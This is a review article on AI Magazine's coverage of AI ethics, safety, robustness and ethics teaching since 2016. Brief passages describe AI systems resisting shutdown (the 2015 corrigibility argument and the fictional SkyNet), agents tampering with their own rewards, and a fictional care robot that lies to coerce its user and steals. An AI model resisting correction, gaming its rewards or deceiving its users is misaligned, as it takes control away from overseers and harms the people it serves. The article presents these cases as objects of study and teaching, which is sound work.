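# AI Magazine on AI ethics, societal impact and safety since 2016

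## AI Magazine and its reports on ethics and safety meetings

*AI Magazine* is the quarterly of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main scientific society for research on AI. Every member of the association receives it, and most research libraries subscribe. Its readers come from all parts of the field, so an author who works on robot planning has to write for people who study language or vision. Since the mid-2010s, the magazine has also printed articles and reports on the ethics, safety and social effects of AI.

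On its website, AAAI describes its quarterly, *AI Magazine*, as "the journal of record for the AI community" but asks authors to keep technical content to a minimum. Most of the magazine consists of feature articles, which explain a subject or argue a position at some length and should make sense on their own. Columns appear regularly and cover narrower topics, such as industry, competitions or AI research in a particular part of the world. Workshop reports are short accounts of meetings, usually written by the organisers, though many organisers don't submit one. These reports warrant some caution because organisers have an interest in their meeting having gone well, and the magazine doesn't publish a second account alongside theirs.

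Professional copyeditors go over every article, and guest editors put together some of the special issues. Library catalogues now list the commercial publisher John Wiley & Sons beside AAAI. Wiley probably became involved with the 2022 volume, though its name also appears in a catalogue record for an older item, *Reports on the 2015 AAAI Workshop Series* (2015).

Trustworthy AI is an umbrella term for systems that are reliable, fair, explainable, safe and accountable enough to justify relying on them. Robustness is a system's ability to keep working safely when its model of the world, its instructions or its inputs are wrong or incomplete. AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. For example, a loan-approval program that copes with very unusual applicants is robust in that respect. Its alignment depends on whether it pursues the bank's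 real purpose or only a number used as a proxy for it.

### The research priorities of 2015

In the Winter 2015 issue, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) divided the computer science of safe AI into four problems in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. Verification means proving that a system has certain formal properties. Validity means making sure that a system with those properties does not still do unwanted things. Security means keeping out people who would manipulate the system, and control means keeping humans able to correct it once it is running. A proof about an AI system has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". The system can still behave badly if φ is false in the real world or ψ is the wrong requirement. Their example of a wrong ψ is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt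 as possible, which repeatedly dumps its dirt on the floor and cleans it up. No proof catches that mistake, because nobody has a formal definition of "desirable" to check ψ against. They then applied the same four categories to much more capable systems. Such a system has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it cannot finish its task once it is off, so they wanted research on "corrigible" systems, which do not resist correction or shutdown. They did not forecast that such capable systems were near, but argued that a non-negligible probability was enough to justify the research, just as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance.

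The article had grown out of a conference earlier that year and was the basis for an open letter with nearly 7,000 signatures. The magazine printed the letter in the same issue, among the letters to the editor. In it, Russell, Dietterich, Horvitz and colleagues (2015) asked for research to make increasingly capable systems robust and beneficial. The ten names on the printed version included Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, the founders of the AI company DeepMind. Russell and colleagues rejected the charge that their agenda was "anti-AI", and they quoted an AAAI panel of 2008–09 that had recorded "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, the idea that machines might improve themselves rapidly and without pause. The panel had also wanted more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems.

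### From two workshops to a conference

*Reports on the 2015 AAAI Workshop Series* lists AI and ethics among the 16 workshops held at AAAI's annual conference in Austin, Texas, in January 2015. The bibliographic database dblp lists the computer scientist Toby Walsh as editor of the workshop's papers, *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics, Papers from the 2015 AAAI Workshop* (2015). The workshop already covered safety, with a paper by Bill Hibbard on agents that corrupt the mechanism that generates their own rewards. Russell and colleagues cited that paper in their article.

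The following year's workshop, in Phoenix on 13 February 2016, had the broader title "AI, Ethics, and Society". Its organisers presented it as a response to growing demand for the subject. The papers listed in dblp's *AAAI Workshop* (2016) cover a range of topics. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares tried to formalise "convergent instrumental goals", the sub-goals (staying switched on, acquiring resources) that would help with almost any final goal. David Abel, James MacGlashan and Michael Littman proposed reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, as a framework for ethical decisions. Emanuelle Burton, Judy Goldsmith and Nicholas Mattei wrote about teaching ethics through a short story. Much of the day was about safety in the narrower sense. The programme that the Future of Life Institute (2016), a think tank, posted beforehand has at least three sessions headed "AI &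 Safety", with Paul Christiano on human oversight and Russell on value alignment. The programme ends with a panel on the most promising research directions "for keeping AI beneficial".

That October, the magazine published *Reports of the 2016 AAAI Workshop Program* (Albrecht, Bouchard and colleagues, 2016), a ten-page summary of the year's workshops. A few months later, *Reports of the AAAI 2016 Spring Symposium Series* (Amato, Amir and colleagues, 2017) covered seven symposia from spring 2016, including one on "Ethical and Moral Considerations in Non-Human Agents".

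A full conference soon took over the workshop's name. AAAI and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest general computing society, run the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, which is now AAAI's main outlet for research on ethics. The second conference met in Honolulu in January 2019. AIES's *Program Guide* (2019) lists sponsors ranging from Google, Facebook and Amazon to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity concerned with threats to human survival. At that point, people worried about extinction and people worried about corporate responsibility were still attending and funding the same conference.

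### The trustworthiness symposia

AAAI also runs symposia, which are smaller than its main conference and separate from it. AAAI (2025) describes them as a place for "emerging AI communities" to hold workshop-style discussions. The first symposium on AI Trustworthiness and Risk Assessment for Challenging Contexts, which covers settings such as security and defence, took place in Arlington, Virginia, in November 2024 and drew forty people from three continents. In the magazine's report on that autumn's symposia, Batarseh, Braunschweig and colleagues trace the meeting to two groups that AAAI had encouraged to join forces: a mostly European and Asia-Pacific community that assesses critical systems, and an American one, centred on the University of West Florida, that studies risk in defence and security.

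The guest speakers came from practical fields, including the military. A programme manager from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spoke about the difficulty of formalising ethics for military use. A scientist from a US Navy medical laboratory presented a project to measure trust mathematically, and a doctor from the Mayo Clinic talked about machine learning in diagnostic laboratories. The organisers made recommendations that few people would oppose: assessing the whole system as well as its parts, involving lawyers and social scientists, and writing regulation that can change as the technology does. They report that all the participants found the event productive and enlightening, and they mention "numerous substantial debates" but do not describe the positions taken.

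The second symposium, in November 2025, left a more informative record. Braunschweig, Cornell and colleagues count 38 participants, 24 papers and five keynotes in *Reports of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence's 2025 Fall Symposium Series*. The report was out by March 2026, when the software company Kitware, whose employee Brian Hu had co-chaired the meeting, drew attention to it in *Advancing Trustworthy AI* (2026). The central question was whether engineers can apply the methods they use to certify aircraft or power plants to systems that include AI, and still give formal guarantees. This is the verification problem that Russell and colleagues described ten years earlier, now extended to large language models. One speaker reported that insurance companies are not yet prepared for the risks of complex AI systems, which is a useful outside check because insurers,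 unlike researchers, have to put a price on failure.

Participants had "diverse" opinions on whether anyone will ever solve the alignment problem, but all agreed that work on it should continue. The report gives no names or arguments for either side. Its recommendations are more specific than those of 2024. In a keynote, Thomas Dietterich called for a new machine learning methodology, with data that covers rare cases and training on as much variation as possible, so that a system can detect when it encounters something new. The chairs concluded that AI researchers should also run studies with human subjects to test claims of trustworthiness and to find out how alignment affects people's outcomes and experience. Showing that a model gives calibrated error estimates does not establish whether a nurse or a pilot relies on it sensibly. AAAI scheduled a third symposium for November 2026, and the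 summary in Goel (2026), in *Call for Contributions*, includes "safe, and assured AI" alongside trustworthiness in its statement of focus.

*Reports of the Workshops Held at the 2025 AAAI Conference*, by Alon, Annunziata and colleagues, describes sharper disagreement at two of the 49 workshops at AAAI's main conference in Philadelphia in early 2025. At the workshop on AI governance, invited panellists argued over voluntary ethics guidelines and binding law. Some valued the flexibility of industry-led schemes, while others held that only enforceable rules would prevent misuse and earn public trust. Many attendees wanted an international body to coordinate AI policy.

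The other workshop was called "Post-Singularity Symbiosis". The singularity is the hypothesised point at which self-improving machines set off runaway growth in intelligence. Hiroshi Yamakawa, who directs the AI Alignment Network, opened with the hypothesis that AI systems will eventually behave peacefully. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville said that superintelligent systems are by nature opaque, unpredictable and difficult to control. Mark Miller, of the software company Agoric, put his hopes in decentralised systems such as blockchains. Evan Miyazono, who runs the organisation Atlas Computing, thought that rules make AI safer than values do, and wanted formal safety specifications and automated checking. A machine can check behaviour against a specification, but people still have to get the specification right, which is the difficulty that the vacuum cleaner example illustrated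 in 2015. The report ends without a common recommendation, and the speakers' views seem too different to have produced one.

The organisers of the 2025 workshop on datasets and evaluators of AI safety and the 2025 symposium on engineering safety-critical AI systems filed no reports. People who follow AAAI's safety meetings through the magazine therefore learn more about the superintelligence workshop than about the datasets and evaluators workshop, which dealt with how to test a language model.

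### What a year of the magazine contains

The newer reports appear on *Interactive AI Magazine*, the quarterly's online companion, and dblp lists none of them in the recent numbered volumes. Titles give a rough measure of what those volumes do contain. dblp's *AI Magazine, Volume 45* (2024) lists 60 items, excluding two entries for issue information. Eleven of them, or 18 per cent, have titles that mention trust, fairness, explanation, misinformation or regulation. Including an article on transparency in news recommendation would raise the count to twelve, or 20 per cent.

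The rule is crude. It includes an item on a weather research institute because the institute's name contains "Trustworthy AI", as well as an article on the "fair and effective" handling of calls for research proposals. It leaves out four articles with "robust" or "robustness" in the title, which would raise the count from eleven to fifteen, a quarter of the volume. The choice of rule makes little difference for alignment. Only one title of the 60, or less than 2 per cent, concerns whether a system keeps pursuing the goals its makers gave it. It is Adeniyi Fasoro's "Engineering AI for provable retention of objectives over time".

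Other years seem to have similarly little on alignment but differ more in the rest of their coverage. Of the 36 items in dblp's *AI Magazine, Volume 43* (2022), only two pass the same test, one on fairness and one on explainability, both about recommender systems. Two more have ethics in the title. The volume again has one article on alignment, in which Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne consider advanced agents that interfere with their own rewards. dblp's *AI Magazine, Volume 46* (2025) lists only 14 items and may be incomplete. Judging by their titles, none is about alignment, but one argues against concern for the welfare of AI systems.

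Volume 45 (2024) opened with a special issue called "Beneficial AI", a word that Russell and colleagues had used in 2015. Twenty of its 24 items introduce the US National AI Research Institutes, a programme of publicly funded research centres, and their work on farming, schooling, care for the elderly, chip design and other subjects. The institutes' own announcement, AI Institutes' *Hot Off the Press*, gives their common aim as AI "for social good". Here AI is beneficial because of the job people give it. Russell and colleagues also hoped for an end to disease and poverty, but they wanted AI to be robust "in the sense that the benefits are guaranteed", and most of their article is about how a system built for a good purpose could still go wrong. A system that monitors crops is beneficial in the 2024 sense, but to meet the 2015 condition its builders would have to show that it does what farmers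 want in a season unlike any in its data.

The two senses have recently begun to overlap again. At the 2025 symposium on AI for social good, about half the talks were about AI itself and the problems that generative models cause, such as deepfakes and the gap between what companies claim about their chatbots' ethics and how the chatbots behave. The organisers described this as new in the round-up by Braunschweig and colleagues.

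### Where the alignment papers go

AAAI does publish a lot of technical work on alignment, but in the proceedings of its main conference. The 2025 conference had a Special Track on AI Alignment alongside its track on social impact, and the alignment track's volume runs to 586 pages (AAAI, 2025). Toby Walsh, who had edited the ethics workshop papers ten years before, was one of its three editors. The track returned in Singapore in January 2026 with 106 papers, according to the contents listed in dblp's *40th AAAI 2026* (2026).

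That number somewhat overstates how much the conference published on alignment. Many of the papers fit any definition of the subject, since they deal with human supervision of systems whose work is hard to check, attacks on the safeguards of language models, or fine-tuning that accidentally makes a model misaligned. Others seem out of place, including one on colour perception in vision models, one on the quality of Chinese essays and one on the diagnosis of melanoma. But even if only half the papers were about alignment, the conference would have published more than fifty on the subject in a single week, compared with one article in the magazine's entire 2024 volume.

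## How Burton and colleagues proposed to teach ethics in AI courses

*Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses*, published in the Summer 2017 issue, is a guide for lecturers who want to add ethics to an AI course. Emanuelle Burton is a scholar of religion and literature, and her five co-authors, Judy Goldsmith, Sven Koenig, Benjamin Kuipers, Nicholas Mattei and Toby Walsh, are computer scientists. Several of the six had contributed to AAAI's ethics workshops of 2015 and 2016.

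Their premise, taken from Peter Han's doctoral dissertation, is that nobody can "simply slap on an ethics module after the fact". If a system has to be ethical from the ground up, its programmers must think about ethics while they work, so universities have to teach them how. Programmers would need this training even if their company hired ethicists to advise them, because the ethicists would depend on them to notice which design choices raise an ethical question.

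### Three theories and why to keep them apart

Deontology treats ethics as obedience to a moral law, and its basic question is "what is my duty?" In Immanuel Kant's version, each person must discover the law for themselves, and a true moral law applies to everyone. Burton and colleagues expect computing students to find this approach familiar, because applying rules to a decision resembles working from axioms in mathematics.

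Utilitarianism is the view that the right action is the one that produces the most total well-being, or "utility", counting everyone's gains and losses. AI researchers do something similar when they build an agent to maximise expected utility, which weights the value of each possible outcome by its probability.

Virtue ethics goes back to Aristotle and centers on the question "who should I be?" It concerns the habits and dispositions that help a person flourish. The most important of these in the article is *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, the ability to judge a particular situation and respond fittingly.

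Burton and colleagues want students to combine the theories eventually, but to learn each one separately first. They see the three theories as different outlooks on what matters, so a question that is urgent in one may look trivial or confused in another. Students who go straight to the point where all three agree will miss this. Burton and colleagues also think that most American students arrive as utilitarians without knowing it, because utilitarianism dominated public argument for over a century and fits a culture that values wealth and individual choice. They offer little evidence for this, only a remark in a 1989 book review and a study of moral dilemmas in virtual reality that they cite for Italy. But the mistake they describe in class is easy to recognise. When asked whether a factory should replace its workers with robots, students may count the benefit to owners, shareholders and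 customers and leave out the workers.

Burton and colleagues use targeted advertising to show how the theories diverge. A utilitarian weighs the income that keeps online services free, and the user's pleasure in finding something useful, against the user's discomfort at being tracked. Depending on the weights, advertising may be a necessary evil or even a good thing. A deontologist might look at the user agreement and conclude that collecting the data is permissible because the user accepted it. A virtue ethicist considers how a good consumer would behave. Such a consumer might ignore the adverts in order to concentrate, or click on some to support the sites. None of the three finds the advertiser in the wrong, though a stricter deontologist would ask whether someone who clicks "accept" on an unread agreement has consented to anything.

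### The care robot, SkyNet and the sentencing software

The magazine printed one case study and sent readers online for two more. The printed one is about *Robot & Frank*, a film in which a retired jewel thief with dementia gets a robot carer from his children. The robot's overriding goal is Frank's health. When Frank says he would rather die eating cheeseburgers than live on cauliflower, the robot tells him that his death would mean the end of its memory too, and he carries on with his walk. It later admits that it doesn't care about its memory and mentioned it only to coerce him. It also takes a sculpture that Frank tried to shoplift, and helps him prepare to rob his rich neighbours because planning a burglary keeps him alert and active.

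The robot is governed by duty, but its duty is to one man and overrides the duties not to lie or steal, so it does not fit Kant's deontology, in which the moral law is universal. Burton and colleagues find virtue ethics more useful. The robot is good at pursuing its ends but lacks practical wisdom. It looks after Frank's body at the expense of his character, so it has a poor grasp even of what caring for him involves. However, virtue ethics assumes an agent with some concern for its own welfare, which the robot lacks. Rule utilitarianism, which judges general rules by their consequences, explains why theft is wrong even if an insurer pays, since everyone is worse off in a society where people have to guard their property. But it gives a designer little help in writing a better goal for the robot.

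The robot has a misspecified goal, meaning one that leads a system to do what nobody wanted when it follows the goal literally. The vacuum cleaner in Russell and colleagues' article had the same fault, but Frank comes to like the result. When the robot offers to add state and federal law to its programming, he tells it to leave things as they are. Burton and colleagues ask whether designers should build ethics into a robot carer or let the people around it guide it. Frank's response is a good argument against relying on those people.

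The longer version that Burton and colleagues posted online adds SkyNet, the military computer in *Terminator 2*. SkyNet controls American strategic defence, learns quickly and becomes self-aware. When its operators panic and try to switch it off, it fires missiles at Russia, knowing that the Russian counter-attack will kill its enemies at home. Burton and colleagues first test SkyNet against Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. A defence system could not obey the First Law, which forbids harming any human. Asimov's later "Zeroth Law", against harming humanity, would rule out a nuclear war but could also make SkyNet useless as a deterrent, because an enemy would know that it could never retaliate. Utilitarianism has the same difficulty, because although the attack is wrong unless SkyNet counts only itself, any believable threat of retaliation may be wrong too. They wonder whether the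 policy of mutually assured destruction is at fault. Virtue ethics is little use for judging SkyNet, so they apply it to the generals, who would never have built SkyNet if they had had more practical wisdom.

They conclude that the mistake was to give SkyNet the nuclear arsenal when nobody could predict what it would do in untested circumstances, and that its intelligence was not the problem. They thought its knowledge and problem-solving were "not too far from the state of the art", which overstated what the technology of 2017 could do. Their advice about power is sensible, and they support it with the stock market "flash crashes" of 2010 and 2015, in which automated trading systems with little understanding of the consequences lost billions of dollars. But power and intelligence are hard to separate completely, since a capable enough system might acquire access that nobody gave it. SkyNet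 also resists being switched off, the problem for which Russell and colleagues had wanted research on corrigible systems. Burton and colleagues include a discussion question on whether it was "reasonable" for SkyNet to fight back.

The third case is about real harm from machine learning systems, which find patterns in past data and will repeat any discrimination in it. Police departments send more officers to districts with high reported crime, and those officers then report more crime there, which seems to confirm the prediction that crime would be high. Some judges use software to estimate whether a prisoner will reoffend after release. With one widely used program, black defendants were twice as likely as white ones to be wrongly labelled high-risk, and white defendants were twice as likely as black ones to be wrongly labelled low-risk. Burton and colleagues took these figures from a newspaper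 article by the researcher Kate Crawford.

In this case, the theories agree that the software is wrong. A deontologist would say it breaks the rule that the law should treat people equally and on their own merits. A virtue ethicist would say it denies whole groups the conditions in which people flourish, and a utilitarian would add that society loses what those people could have contributed. This gives students three ways to explain the wrong, but a programmer also has to decide what a fair score would be, and the theories as presented don't settle that. The case is still the most useful of the three for a student about to start work, and it's a pity that the magazine's print edition included only the burglar case.

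### From one lecture to a full course

In the lesson plan, students first discuss the ethical issues that AI raises, such as who is liable for a wrong decision or whether a system may pretend to be human. They then learn the three theories and apply them to a case. A lecturer can spread this over several lectures or a full semester or, if short of time, fit it into one lecture and set another case as group homework. The one-lecture version is hard to reconcile with the paper's own advice, because students can hardly get to know three theories on their own terms and also analyse a film in an hour.

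Lecturers can take cases from news stories, but Burton and colleagues prefer science fiction. They borrow the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's argument that readers of fiction care about the characters but judge with less bias because their own interests are not at stake. Science fiction also lets a class discuss technology that does not exist yet.

Burton and colleagues discuss superintelligence only briefly. They write that the singularity is "likely to be a low-probability problem" compared with jobs or autonomous weapons, "but obviously the stakes are extremely high". They do not estimate this probability or say how much class time a small chance of disaster deserves. Walsh explained his doubts about the singularity in a separate article for the magazine.

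They are less certain whether AI systems have moral standing, meaning whether it matters for a system's own sake how people treat it. They report firm denials from the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and in a set of British principles for robotics. They find this fairly easy to accept for the robots of 2017, but suggest that robots might soon develop a unique body of knowledge and a relationship to it, and so "may or may not" deserve more consideration. This is an odd criterion, since many people would first ask whether the robot can suffer. Their classroom example is *Robot & Frank*. At the end, Frank wipes the robot's memory, at its urging, to escape arrest, and they say that he has "essentially killed his friend", although the robot has told him that it isn't alive.

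### What became of the textbook

Burton and colleagues state in their conclusion that science fiction "achieves better student learning, retention, and understanding". The only support the article gives is that their course has been "popular with students". They cite earlier papers about the course but report no test results and no comparison with a class taught another way.

Burton, Goldsmith and Mattei were already writing a textbook, which they finished with two more authors. MIT Press published the 486-page *Computing and Technology Ethics* in 2023. It includes twelve science fiction stories by writers such as Ken Liu and Paolo Bacigalupi. The book also corrects the narrowness of the 2017 article. Burton, Goldsmith and colleagues told AIhub that going beyond the traditional western "big 3" was important to them, and they added communitarianism, feminist ethics, responsibility ethics and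 the capabilities approach, which looks at what people are able to do and be.

In *Experience Report*, Burton, Goldsmith and colleagues (2026) describe courses at six universities that have used it. At the University of Illinois Chicago, about three quarters of students reported more empathy or compassion for other people. At Carleton University in Canada, the average course rating was 4.73 out of 5. There were also complaints. Some students in Chicago found the course "too much like an English class", and many at Kentucky read the stories and skipped the textbook. At Simmons University in Boston, students wanted a system that would tell them what was right, and the competing harms and benefits frustrated them. The evidence is still limited to course evaluations and students' reflections, and three of the six instructors co-wrote the book.

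The 2026 report gives a better argument for fiction than the 2017 article did. Readers of a story have to notice the ethical problem among other things, as they would at work, whereas in a case study somebody has already picked it out. None of the six courses tested this, but a lecturer could do so by giving half a class stories and the other half case studies, and seeing which half finds more ethical problems in a new project.

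### Harvard's Embedded EthiCS

Harvard began a different approach in 2017. Grosz, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Embedded EthiCS*, explain that even students who cared about ethics stopped considering it when given a technical design task. A separate ethics course might not change that, so the programme puts short modules into many computing courses, in the hope that repetition will make considering ethics a habit. A philosopher and the course's lecturer choose a problem that arises from the technical material. The philosopher then teaches one or two classes on it and sets an assignment, which should count towards the grade.

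Fourteen courses took part in the first three semesters. The machine learning module covered the same kind of software as the 2017 bias case but went further into the mathematics. It taught an "impossibility" result: if two groups reoffend at different rates and the predictions are imperfect, a risk score generally cannot mean the same thing for both groups and also make each kind of error equally often in both. Someone therefore has to choose which kind of fairness to give up, and knowing this prepares students better than learning only that bias is wrong.

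At least 80 per cent of responding students in every course surveyed found the ethics class interesting. Results were more mixed on whether it had helped them think more clearly. The lowest figure, 60 per cent, came from the introductory AI course, though few students seem to have answered there, judging by the round percentages. Grosz and colleagues acknowledged that they had not measured any long-term effect.

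Some students were unimpressed. In *What's Going On With Embedded EthiCS?*, a 2023 article for the student newspaper, Lattman counted about 50 people at an ethics lecture for a course of nearly 200. She learned to distinguish kinds of responsibility but not what to do if a manager told her to write a harmful algorithm. One student complained that the right answer was usually obvious in advance, while others enjoyed the lectures. The programme has still grown. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Technically, it's possible. Ethically, it's complicated* (2025), requests from lecturers have exceeded its capacity since ChatGPT appeared, and it has helped Stanford, Toronto and other universities start their own programmes. Its director recommends the model partly because a university can introduce it without waiting for new staff or course approvals. That is a good practical reason, but it doesn't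 show that students learn more.

### What studies of ethics teaching have measured

The University of Toronto has studied its modules more systematically. According to the summaries on the Embedded Ethics Education Initiative's *Publications and Presentations* page, a 2022 study found that two modules in an early programming course raised students' interest in ethics and their confidence in dealing with ethical issues. Somerset reports in *Notes on “Embedding Ethics in Computer Science Courses”* that the study compared 217 students who had the modules with 624 who did not, and that the researchers did not assign them at random. A 2023 follow-up found that more modules were not necessarily better and that a modest number, spread over a degree, might be enough, which would suit lecturers who can spare only one or two classes each. A third study, in 2024, suggested that the modules helped students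 recognise and handle ethical problems on work placements, but it relied partly on the students' own reports.

Ethics courses may strengthen students' faith in technical fixes along with their confidence in acting on ethical concerns. For *Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index* (2025), Padiyath, Fiesler and colleagues surveyed 464 American computing students and professionals. Those who had taken an ethics or professionalism course were more confident that they could act on ethical concerns, and more inclined to think that employers would respond. They also agreed more with "techno-solutionist" statements, such as that computing can solve any problem with enough resources. The link with techno-solutionism was weaker than the link with personal confidence (standardised coefficients of 0.17 and 0.30), and the survey cannot show that the courses caused either. If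 they did, some students are leaving ethics courses believing that ethical problems are technical puzzles, which is close to the opposite of what Burton and colleagues wanted.

Very little of this research covers what people do later. The position paper *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) lists as an open question whether students taught ethics in a theory course reason any better about it in their next technical course. The study that comes closest to testing behaviour is *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026), in which Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States about their job searches. Almost all came from universities that teach some ethics. Pay came first among six considerations, with an average rank of 2.3, and ethical concerns came last, at 5.0. One respondent would accept an internship "from Satan"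 to avoid homelessness. Of those who had applied to a company whose conduct conflicted with their stated concerns, only 55 per cent said that knowing about the conduct made them less likely to apply.

The sample is small and there is no comparison group, so students without any ethics teaching might have cared even less. Still, between 50 and 83 per cent of respondents asked about a company's questionable conduct already had some awareness of it, depending on the issue. A course that mainly taught them to recognise ethical problems would have come too late or addressed the wrong problem. Abdalla and colleagues think ethics teaching will be most useful to students who have other jobs to choose from.

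## Articles on making AI systems robust and trustworthy

A programmer who notices every ethical problem in a design still needs technical methods for situations that nobody anticipated. Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher at Oregon State University and a signatory of the 2015 open letter, devoted his 2016 AAAI presidential address to such methods. The magazine published it in the Fall 2017 issue as *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2017).

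### Why Dietterich wanted robust AI

AI was improving fast when Dietterich spoke. Google's speech recogniser got 23 per cent of words wrong in 2013 and only 8 per cent in 2015. He worried that results like these were encouraging people to extend AI from low-risk uses, such as choosing adverts, to ones where a mistake could kill someone or cause a financial disaster. Companies were developing self-driving cars and surgical robots, trading programs were acting too fast for anyone to check each trade, and researchers wanted AI to help run power grids. He thought the technology was not yet robust enough for any of these uses.

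He was most worried about autonomous weapons, because a single flaw copied across a robot force could be devastating. He opposed deploying them without strong guarantees for the robots and their human operators together, and he thought a treaty banning them "would be a safer course for humanity to follow". The Future of Life Institute and the US National Science Foundation each paid for part of his work.

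Dietterich names five things that a high-stakes system must withstand: mistakes by its human operators, misspecified goals, cyberattacks, errors in its model of the world, and aspects of the world that its model leaves out. His example of a misspecified goal is a passenger who tells a self-driving car to get to the airport as soon as possible. A car that followed this instruction literally might break the law, run over pedestrians and kill its passenger. He calls misspecifying a goal a "particularly serious" kind of human error, but the rest of the address is about the last two items.

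Those two correspond to known unknowns and unknown unknowns. The designers of a self-driving car may not know how slippery a wet road will be, but they can put a range of values in the model, so this is a known unknown. If nobody has thought of one-wheeled electric boards, the model has no place for them, and the first one to appear on the road is an unknown unknown.

Better engineering cannot remove every unknown unknown, because no list of the conditions for an action is ever complete. For example, a car needs fuel and a charged battery to start, but it also won't start if a potato is blocking the tailpipe. Even if someone could write a complete model, it would be a bad idea. As a rough rule, a learned model's error rate grows with its complexity and shrinks with the amount of training data, so a model of everything would need an impossible amount of data.

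### Eight ideas

Four of Dietterich's eight ideas deal with known unknowns. Robust optimisation looks for a plan that still works when an imaginary adversary changes the numbers in the model by a limited total amount. Regularisation penalises complexity so that models don't simply memorise their training data. Risk-sensitive objectives give extra weight to bad outcomes, and robust inference treats the model's probabilities as uncertain too.

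For unknown unknowns, Dietterich suggests detecting when a model no longer applies, using causal models because they carry over better to new conditions, combining several methods in a portfolio, and expanding the model with more knowledge. There is good evidence for portfolios, at least on logic puzzles. SATzilla, a program that chooses among several solvers, solved 92 per cent of 1,490 problems within twenty minutes each, compared with 80 per cent for the best single solver. But solvers can verify that a solution is correct, and Dietterich points out that a group of machine learning models usually can't.

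### Planning for the worst outcomes

Most planning software maximises the expected, or average, return, which can be high even when some outcomes are disastrous. Dietterich mentions conservation plans whose expected result looks good even though the species dies out a quarter of the time. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is instead the average of only the worst outcomes, such as the worst 10 per cent.

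Suppose policy A returns 0 with probability 0.1 and 8 otherwise, while policy B always returns 5. A's mean is 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, so an ordinary planner chooses A. On the worst 10 per cent of outcomes, however, A scores 0 and B scores 5, so a planner that maximises CVaR at that level chooses B.

This caution also protects against a wrong model. An adversary who can multiply any probability in the model by up to 10, as long as the probabilities still add up to 1, can raise A's chance of failure from 0.1 to 1. A's mean then falls to 0, the same as its score on the worst 10 per cent, while B still returns 5. Dietterich cites a 2015 proof by Chow and colleagues that maximising the average of the worst fraction α of outcomes gives the same policy as maximising the mean against an adversary who can multiply probabilities by up to 1/α. If the policy involves many steps, this limit applies to the product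 of all the changes along the way, so the adversary cannot multiply by 10 at every step.

The protection can lead to a worse choice. Against an adversary with a budget of η (up to 10), A's mean is 8 × (1 − 0.1η), which drops below 5 only when η is more than 3.75. B is therefore better only if the real chance of failure is above 37.5 per cent, almost four times what the model predicts. Somebody has to judge how wrong the model could be without help from the proof.

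CVaR also has two limits that matter for safety. First, it does not guard against outcomes to which the model assigns zero probability, because the adversary can only multiply probabilities. Second, it assumes that the returns measure what people want, so it would make the vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt and cleans it up again do so more reliably.

### Detecting what a system has never seen

Dietterich encountered unknown unknowns in his own work on insects. Scientists judge the health of a stream by the insects in it, and identifying them by hand is slow, so his group trained a vision system to recognise 54 categories of insect. The system did well on test images of those categories. But a net dragged through a stream also picks up leaves, twigs and other species, and the classifier had to assign each of these to one of its 54 categories.

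The obvious remedy was to let the system reject images when its confidence was low. When it was set so that both kinds of error occurred at the same rate, the system still rejected over a fifth of the insects it should have recognised and mislabelled over a fifth of the new objects as known insects. Dietterich considered this equal error rate of more than 20 per cent "unacceptably high".

His group then put a separate anomaly detector in front of the classifier to screen out anything unlike the training data. They tested it on letters of the alphabet, with A and B as the known categories and C to Z as the new ones. The detector did better than a standard method based on the classifier's confidence. But to miss fewer than 5 per cent of the new letters, it had to reject 50 per cent of the As and Bs, an error rate that would require a laboratory to identify half of its familiar insects by hand.

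By 2024, detection had improved but was still unreliable. The talk *AI in Open Worlds* (Dietterich, 2024) reports results as AUROC scores, the chance that a detector rates a random new item as more unusual than a random familiar one. Guessing scores 0.5, and the anomaly detector from the letter test scored only 0.51 on photographs when it used features from a deep neural network. A simpler method, which treats an image as new if the network gives no category a high score, achieved between 0.73 and 0.91 on various tests.

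Dietterich and a colleague found that the simpler method mostly responds to the absence of familiar features. An elephant looks new to a network that has never seen one because its head doesn't activate the features for known animals, and its trunk matters little. This is a weakness because a network that does know elephants would accept one with wings, and an ordinary animal half hidden behind a tree could set off a false alarm. Dietterich expected foundation models, which learn from huge general collections of data, to help a great deal because they can represent far more of the world, but he warned that what they have learned may be unreliable.

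The magazine returned to the subject in 2025 with "Open issues in open world learning" by Steve Cruz, Katarina Doctor, Christopher Funk and Walter Scheirer, which dblp lists in volume 46. Scheirer had presented eight open issues in a talk of the same name (Scheirer, 2024), which drew on a DARPA research programme about novelty. He said that detecting and describing novelty "turn out to be really hard", and that detection is not useful by itself. A self-driving car, for example, constantly encounters new things, most of them harmless, so it also has to work out which ones matter and change its plans.

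Scheirer also doubted the test results. Researchers who know what novelties a test contains can build a detector for just those, so he wanted the people who design the novelties to be strictly separate from those who design the detectors. He thought standard scores, including the area under the curve that Dietterich reports, were inadequate because they measure only classification. The field didn't have a good theory of novelty either. A later review, *Information Theory in Open-world Machine Learning* (2025), likewise calls the lack of a unified theory the central obstacle. In his keynote at the 2025 trustworthiness symposium, nine years after the address, Dietterich was still asking for systems that can detect something new.

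### Explanation as a route to trust

Another way to make AI trustworthy is to have it explain its decisions, so that people can judge when to rely on it. In 2016 DARPA started a large programme on explainable AI, which David Gunning and David Aha described in the magazine in 2019. According to Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, the programme's central aim was users' trust, and it brought "post-hoc" explanation into the mainstream. A post-hoc method leaves the original model unchanged and adds an approximate account of its behaviour, such as a list of the inputs that most affected a decision. The European Union also adopted its data protection regulation in 2016, and the regulation's "right to explanation" gave companies a legal reason to be interested in explainable AI.

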